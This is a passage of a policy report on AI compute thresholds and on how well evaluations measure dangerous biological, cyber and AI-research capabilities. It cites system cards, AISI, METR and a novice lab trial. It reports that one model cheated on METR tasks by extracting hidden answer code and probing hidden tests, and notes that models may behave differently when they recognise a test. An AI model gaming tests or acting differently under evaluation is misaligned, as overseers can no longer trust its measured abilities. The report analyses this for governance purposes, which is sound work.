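Such growth looks manageable for regulators on a rough estimate, though Kumar and Manning worry that it could strain them. Going from 30 models to 165 adds an average of about 37 a year. If each takes thirty staff-days to examine, as in the invented example near the start of this report, that is about 1,100 staff-days a year, or about five full-time people. The top of the interval would require about ten. Skilled examiners are scarce and some models would need far longer, but a government could hire that many if it wanted to. A greater concern is that, as methods improve, dangerous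 models may no longer be among those that cross the compute threshold.

### How fast the proxy drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in

log 10 / log r years.

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years if training efficiency triples every year, or after 1.3 years if it improves sixfold every year.

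| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Compute needed if it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for a model with this ability falls below the American states' threshold almost immediately. It falls below the EU's threshold in the third year at the slower rate and in the second year at the faster rate.

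These rates are assumptions, but DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. Its training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4 given earlier, and DeepSeek reported results comparable with the leading closed models of late 2024, which were better than the original GPT-4. An eightfold reduction in 21 months is a little over threefold a year. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and the GPT-4 figure is an outsider's guess, but the comparison shows that a model trained with compute well below the EU's threshold can match systems above it.

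The savings from cheaper chips and better methods also multiply each other. If efficiency triples every year and computation gets cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, an ability that cost $104 million to produce in 2024, on Clark's figures, would cost about $340,000 in 2028. By then, a fixed threshold would exempt nearly everyone who could afford to build a model with the ability it was meant to cover.

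A regulator could lower the compute threshold every year to match efficiency gains. Heim and Koessler treat that as the fastest it might need to fall, and think it could reasonably fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise. A lower threshold covers more startups and academics, who can least afford to comply, and costs the regulator more to oversee, which are both reasons to raise it. Society might also get better at defending itself, so that an ability that was dangerous in 2026 matters less in 2029.

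### Lines that move with the frontier

Some proposals set the threshold relative to the state of the field. It could be a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which produces the steady 14 to 16 models a year in the forecast. Hooker prefers a percentile of the models released in a given year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from Cohere, whose research arm Hooker then led, suggests using the top scorers on a regularly updated set of tests, with separate thresholds for different kinds of model.

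The EU's AI Act defines the models of concern as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Heim and Koessler read this definition as a moving standard, which would oblige the European Commission to keep updating the compute threshold.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the workload steady by no longer covering older levels of ability. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year, the long-run rate that Heim and Koessler give, and training efficiency triples each year. If a dangerous ability takes just enough compute to reach the threshold this year, then next year the threshold will be four times higher and the ability will take a third of the compute, so a new model with that ability will need only one-twelfth of the threshold. The year after, it will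 need 1/144. Progress at the frontier doesn't make the ability any safer if it still helps terrorists.

This may be acceptable if the compute threshold exists only to spot new dangers when they first appear. The Transformer article makes that case, and proposes testing each new generation of the largest models and raising the threshold if nothing alarming turns up. But if something alarming does turn up, a rising threshold is the wrong tool for tracking that ability in cheaper models, a problem the article sets aside.

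A relative threshold would also make a company's duties depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may keep secret. If one company trained a model ten times larger than anything before it, every new model at the old frontier would be right at the cutoff. A percentile threshold can instead cover too many models. If developers release 1,000 models in a year and the rules cover the top 1 percent, ten are covered. If hobbyists release another 1,000 tiny models, the rules cover twenty, though the ten additions are no more dangerous than before. Nobody can calculate a year's percentile until the year is over.

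### What the count leaves out

Hooker, the most prominent critic of compute thresholds, concludes that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

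This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Much of the small model's success came from training it for longer. Both models were also below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison shows that compute ranks models poorly among those that regulators ignore, but not that any of those models were dangerous.

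Her objection about what happens outside the main training run is stronger. In distillation, for example, a large "teacher" model generates examples for a smaller "student" model to learn from. Suppose Llama's 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of examples, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens that include them.

| What the developer counts | FLOP |
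|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also the writing of the lessons | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's own training | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Only the last method puts the student over the EU's threshold. But a rule that always counted the teacher's compute would also catch a toy model that had learned to tell jokes from the same teacher. Neither counting nor ignoring the teacher's compute tracks danger, which depends on how much of the teacher's dangerous ability the student picked up.

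A model can also use more computation after training, when somebody asks it a question. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of working instead of 1,000 uses about a hundred times the computation on that question, and its training total doesn't change. A user can also ask many times and keep the best answer. If a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of twenty, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts is

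1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent.

This works for hacking because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt succeeded. It helps much less with a pathogen, where each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper figure, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could do what would otherwise take 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. They also argue that the same improvements help large models, often more than small ones, so a small model is unlikely to overtake one trained with far more compute. That is a fair defence of using compute to find the most capable model, but an attacker can use a much less capable one if it is good enough for the attack.

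Lawmakers chose compute as the measure when bigger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes signs at the start of 2025 that this was ending. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Leading models were training on around 15 trillion tokens, out of a world stock that one estimate put at 300 trillion. If new capabilities now came from reasoning and synthetic data, the EU's compute threshold might not cover their source unless regulators interpreted computation "used for training" quite broadly.

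Compute thresholds are convenient partly because so few companies can cross them, and Caputo also expected that to change if large training runs stopped yielding gains. The leaders would need fewer of the best chips, prices would fall, and many more companies could reach the same level. Regulators would then face more developers, each trying something different, with less idea of where the next advance would come from. Caputo didn't claim this was certain. He thought companies would look for new ways to make progress by using more computation, which would favour the largest again.

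AISI found jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, which show that progress has not levelled off since then. This rules out one of Caputo's possible futures, in which abilities bunch together at a ceiling, but it doesn't make the thresholds more reliable. If the new abilities came mostly from methods that the training-compute count leaves out, compute is a worse guide to danger than it was in 2024. AISI's results don't show how much each method contributed.

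Transformer replies that regulators could also count the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards correct answers, or even the compute used to answer users. Counting reinforcement learning seems workable, because the developer does that training and can total the compute before release. Counting the compute used for answers is much harder, because users decide how long a model works on a problem, and if the weights are published, the developer never finds out. Transformer also points to versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered a model if its compute, its cost or its similarity to other covered models was high enough. The article admits that the similarity test is a fudge. The test also brings back the difficulty that compute was supposed to avoid, since somebody must measure what the model can do.

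### Staying under the line, and checking who does

Cohere predicts that developers will try to stay below a threshold by limiting training compute where they can and improving their models in other ways. Its primer gives no example of a developer that has done so. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how regulators set the threshold, but the prediction is plausible because some French firms stayed at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50.

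Even if some developers were doing this, the data might not show it. Economists could see the French cluster because they had records of very many firms, with an exact headcount for each. Only about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and the two estimates for Llama differ by 16 percent. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the line. The motive would also be unclear. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that startups, universities and most Chinese companies already have strong reasons to save compute, and that a threshold adds another. A capable model just under the line may therefore come from a developer who was short of chips. Company documents showing that managers had scaled down a planned run because of the law would be much better evidence.

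Developers can also stay under a threshold by building on one another's work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. A company that downloads a large open-weight model and trains it to be better at hacking might add 10^23 FLOP of its own. Whether it has crossed the EU's threshold depends on whether it must count the original developer's compute too.

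Nobody independently verifies most training compute totals. They come from developers' own reports or from outsiders who guess at the inputs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk under existing law, so the accuracy of these totals could matter even where no threshold applies. A cloud company could check a customer's total against its own records of chips and hours used, but a developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to make that check.

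Transformer considers secret training runs very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs but less so near 10^25 FLOP, where a run costs a few million dollars and a developer can undercount its compute while describing its method openly. It can do this where the rules are vague by leaving out the compute used for reinforcement learning or for the teacher model.

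## How well dangerous capabilities can be measured

Developers can miscount training compute, but they largely agree on what they are counting. A capability threshold, by contrast, starts as a written description of a danger. Someone has to turn that description into tests, run them on a model and decide whether the results mean that the model has crossed the threshold. Errors at any of these steps can affect the conclusion.

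### From wording to verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has released newer versions since. The system card covers every step for a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

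This wording doesn't specify how much help is significant, or what baseline to compare it with. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, success becomes ten times as likely, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. Two careful testers could disagree about whether that model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic cannot ask novices to build a weapon, so it chooses tasks that stand in for parts of the process. In three automated tasks, the model is asked to plan how to acquire a pathogen, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. All three are done on a computer, so they leave out the laboratory work. Anthropic also doubts that the DNA test measures what it should, because the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept some that would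 never produce a working virus. Anthropic intends to stop using that test.

A test must also elicit the model's full ability. Safety training makes the model refuse many requests about weapons, which would lower its scores, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without that training. Even this version sometimes refused or did worse than it could have. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment.

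Anthropic then compares each score with a level it considers notable.

| Test | Notable level | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a pathogen (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for 1 pathogen |

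On one planning task, the model passed by 0.01. It scored far above the experts on the virology questions, but a recent update to that test shows that small differences between models can depend on the version used. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. If the cutoff were 0.57, the update would have changed which of the two models exceeded it.

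Anthropic concludes from this evidence that the model's abilities "may cross" CB-1. It says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, but treats the model as having crossed. Anthropic expresses less doubt in the summary at the front of the card, where it writes that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. There is no formula for deriving either statement from the three scores.

Judgment plays an even larger role for CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the few experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. In one test, models and people predicted from limited data how well RNA sequences would perform, then designed better ones. On average, Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them at prediction. It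 also passed the level considered notable on a test about the outer shells of viruses. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Experts who worked with it had found that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

The experts disagreed about how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. Anthropic accepts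 that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That seems to be evidence that the model crossed the threshold, though only five teams took part and they were planning a crop's defence rather than designing a weapon.

### How much the set-up matters

Some choices in elicitation look like technical details. One is the choice of harness, the software that passes a model problems during a long test and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves, doesn't test anything dangerous, but it gives an unusually clear measurement of how much a harness can affect results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden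 reasoning and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent, which Astra achieved in OpenAI's own harness. Many people compared it with the 7.8 percent that the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 34 points more in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none than it did in the standard harness with maximum effort.

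OpenAI had already noticed the problem with Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its employees say they were surprised that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record as it grew. When they changed these two settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

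OpenAI looked for the fault because it wanted a higher score. On a bioweapons test, developers welcome a low score because it lets them release a model with fewer safeguards. A similar fault there could therefore go unnoticed for much longer.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because the standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A threshold for danger should use the higher result, since an attacker can pick whichever harness works best. If the same gap appeared in a test of dangerous ability with a cutoff of 80 percent, the choice of harness would determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

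### What novices did in a laboratory

A model's high score in virology matters for CB-1 only if people who know very little about the subject can learn from the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours each weekday in an equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and their only training in laboratory methods was in safety.

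The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Given the success rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

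The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded.

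A regulator could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, but not that the models made no difference, because the interval includes both a reduction of a quarter and a doubling. The trial also doesn't show whether the models met Karnofsky's example of a threshold, which treats a chance of success above 10 percent as substantial. With four successes among 77 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. His example also differs from the trial in that the novice has six months and must obtain the equipment and release the weapon as well as make it.

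A threshold worded this way could be crossed even if AI made no difference. The group without AI did about as well as the others, so if novices had passed 10 percent with AI, they might have passed it with a search engine too. A threshold meant to detect danger from AI has to compare people who have the model with people who don't, which requires a second group and makes the trial larger.

Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology tests, including the virology questions that Anthropic uses, but good test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors an expert might have noticed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

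The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the results came out the following February. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because models keep improving and people keep getting better at using them. A company can't wait eight months for results on each new model, so trials like this are more useful for checking how far to trust quicker tests. This one is a reason to discount high virology scores when the threat is a novice, but less of a reason when the user is an expert.

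### When the tasks run out

The nonprofit METR (2026) measures how much software work AI models can do on their own. It gives a model tasks of different lengths and estimates its time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

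| How METR counts attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the middle row is wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years, because leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust, and the highest is beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. The highest is also about 24 times the lowest, so if time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

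There are arguments for each way of counting. Treating cheating as failure is a sensible default, because someone who wants working software gains nothing from a program that copies the answer. But Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, in which case the default understates its ability. And if the worry is that AI systems will escape their developers' control, exploiting a flaw in a test is evidence of the relevant skill.

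Even so, METR does not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it meets the "Critical" level of OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. Both judgments may well be right, but a judgment that relies on the trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when a regulator would most want a measurement.

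### How often an attack has to succeed

AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network looks easier to interpret, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version finished in 6 of 10. Whether either version counts as able to carry out such an attack depends on the success rate required.

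| Required success | Earlier version (3 of 10) | Later version (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in ten attempts | Crossed | Crossed |
| At least half the time | Not crossed | Crossed |
| At least 80 percent of the time | Not crossed | Not crossed |

METR uses a 50 percent success rate for its time horizons, and AISI prefers 80 percent. An attacker who can keep trying may need a much lower rate. Five independent attempts at 30 percent each give about an 83 percent chance of at least one success, provided that failures have no consequences for the attacker. They had none in AISI's simulation, because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access to them, but it can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. A threshold defined only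 as "can carry out a cyberattack" would not distinguish between these two cases.

Ten attempts are also too few to establish a success rate. After 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 7 to 65 percent, and after 6 in 10 it runs from 26 to 88 percent, so two equally able versions could get these different results through luck. The later version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is further evidence that it was better. But AISI would need about a hundred attempts to know its success rate to within 10 percentage points.

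The result also depends on how much computation AISI allows. It let the models process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. On its set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Without the 2.5 million limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Only six tasks in the set would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit.

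### Measuring a doubling in AI research

The simulated attack would take an expert 20 hours, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns months of work by a whole company. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. To test for this, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

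Anthropic does most of the rating itself. It gives the most weight to its own experience of using the model for research and engineering, where Mythos 5.1 did not seem close to replacing its staff, especially senior staff. Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, in which a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another AI model grades the answers. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The company no longer uses its older automated research tests because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them.

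Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with an index that combines scores from many tests. Mythos 5.1 scores 162, Opus 5 scores 161 and Mythos 5 scores 159. Each score has an uncertainty interval about 10 points wide, so the index can't show which of the three is ahead, though it may reveal a large change in the trend over several models. Anthropic also has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but it has removed many of them from its public reports because it considers them too sensitive.

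Anthropic's survey of its technical staff about the earlier Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to infer a company's progress from individual productivity gains. Staff reported, on average, about a fourfold gain in productivity compared with using no AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Both figures could be correct. If half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, making the coding four times as fast reduces the total to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. METR suspects that the staff also overestimated their gains.

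In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI for Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same conclusion. In November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

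These findings are compatible because the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused. Finding that part requires an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI. Suppose its pace has doubled, and more chips and staff alone would have raised it by half. AI then accounts for a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3, which is well below the threshold. But if the easy improvements were also running out, and that would have cut the pace by a third, the company would have moved at 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 times its old pace without AI. AI would then account for the whole doubling, and the company would have crossed the threshold. Nobody can observe Anthropic without its AI, so choosing between these explanations is a matter of judgment.

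Anthropic believes its recent models have been a key factor in sustaining its current rate of progress. If so, AI could already be responsible for much of that progress without visibly changing the trend, and a test that looks for acceleration beyond the current rate would miss AI's contribution.

The measurement also comes late. Anthropic says its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. A doubling has to continue for some time before anyone can call it sustained, and by then the company will have been working at the faster pace for months. Anthropic also updated the threshold's wording before the August 2026 risk report, so readers comparing verdicts over time have to check whether they refer to the same version.

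### Whether the remedies help

Error bars are the simplest remedy. When the main problem is a small sample, they help keep a regulator from reading too much into the difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10. But they usually don't include uncertainty about the choice of method. METR's interval for Sol under its usual rule is 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of its other estimates. Publishing the result under every reasonable method, as METR did for handling cheating, gives the reader more information than the interval alone.

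Outside testers have less reason than a developer to prefer a low score. METR reported that Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its harness, and AISI publishes results that companies might not advertise. But outsiders often depend on the company for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

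METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, but METR also ran three tests of its own. It concluded, as Anthropic had, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Because the two shared so much evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate measurements would have been. METR's own tests added evidence of a marked improvement at speeding up the training of a small language model, and of below-expert performance at open-ended research. METR was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

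Deeper access seems to improve the evidence but make it harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on a private supplement that included results from the company's internal monitoring. For the November report on the pace of development, METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic then removed a good deal from the published version. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. A government tester with a legal right to the same information could at least publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing access.

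Harder tasks would restore some of the range that current tests have lost. AISI is building new simulations and adding active defenders, which should also bring the results closer to real attacks. The gain may not last long, because if time horizons double every four months, the longest tasks need to become eight times as long every year to keep up. Testers also have to measure how long the tasks take people. Timing five experts on one 100-hour task uses 500 hours of skilled work, and a test needs many such tasks. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its existing tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest.

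These remedies will still leave many results unclear, so a regulator also needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof. The next table applies two such rules to results from this section, using invented cutoffs.

| Result and 95 percent interval | Invented cutoff | If the regulator must prove a crossing | If the developer must rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) | 2 times | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
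| Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 24 hours | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| Later Mythos Preview finishes 60 percent of attacks (26 to 88) | 50 percent | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |

Every interval includes its cutoff, so all three verdicts depend on the rule. For CB-1, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the threshold because it can't be confident that the model hasn't. For the pace of AI research, it treats the absence of a clear doubling as evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The second standard is much easier to meet than the first when measurement is slow and noisy.

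The rule also affects who benefits from an imprecise test. A developer gains from small samples and wide intervals when the regulator must prove a crossing, but has a reason to pay for better evidence when it must rule one out itself. If the estimate in the biology trial had stayed at 1.42, ruling out a doubling would have taken roughly 500 novices instead of 153, and probably a wider variety of tasks. That would be expensive, but perhaps worth it for a company that would otherwise have to restrict a profitable model.

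Anthropic's practice suggests a developer may respond differently. The company says that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards cost less than the trial, accepting them is the obvious choice, and testers can turn to open questions. The regulator then needs to know how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them, which requires separate tests.

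## What developers did as models reached their thresholds

AI companies have seldom been able to prove that a model crossed one of their thresholds. In the earliest cases, Anthropic and OpenAI added the safeguards anyway because they couldn't rule out a crossing. Later crossings were more burdensome to act on. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and OpenAI had stopped work that no threshold covered because of an accident.

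### Three frameworks

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two levels for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. For a model rated Critical, it needs such safeguards during development too. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, and top management can reject the recommendation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, sets a lower "alert threshold" ahead of each critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.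 The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

### Acting because nobody could rule it out

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was meant for models that might help people with modest skills and money to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In a trial described in that model's system card, people with access to Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

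Under ASL-3, Anthropic made the model's weights harder to steal and installed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that the threshold had pushed it to build more accurate classifiers and that the whole standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The company is praising its own policy, but the classifiers block requests about the same weapons that the threshold covered. The threshold explains that focus better than general growth in a safety team would.

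OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High and added monitoring for dangerous biology requests. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had already set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

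The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which OpenAI published two months earlier, defines a High model as one that can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. Scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 to 76 percent between August and November 2025, so as a precaution OpenAI began to plan as though every new model could reach High. It also called the GPT-5.3-Codex rating a precaution. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

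In all three cases the company treated an uncertain result as a crossing, so poor measurement led to earlier safeguards. But the safeguards were manageable, and neither company had to withhold its product. A company has less reason to treat an uncertain result as a crossing when doing so would prevent a release.

### A restriction that no threshold required

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model was the first to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic stated in the system card that its scaling policy had not required this restriction. The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, but no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

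Tests of a dangerous ability were evidently enough to make Anthropic restrict the model, even without a preset cutoff. A supporter of thresholds could reply that Anthropic's thresholds for other dangers were the reason it had a team to run those tests and a habit of tying releases to the results. A cyber threshold would still have made the decision more predictable. Without one, customers and rivals could not know in advance what would lead Anthropic to restrict a model or lift the restriction.

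### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

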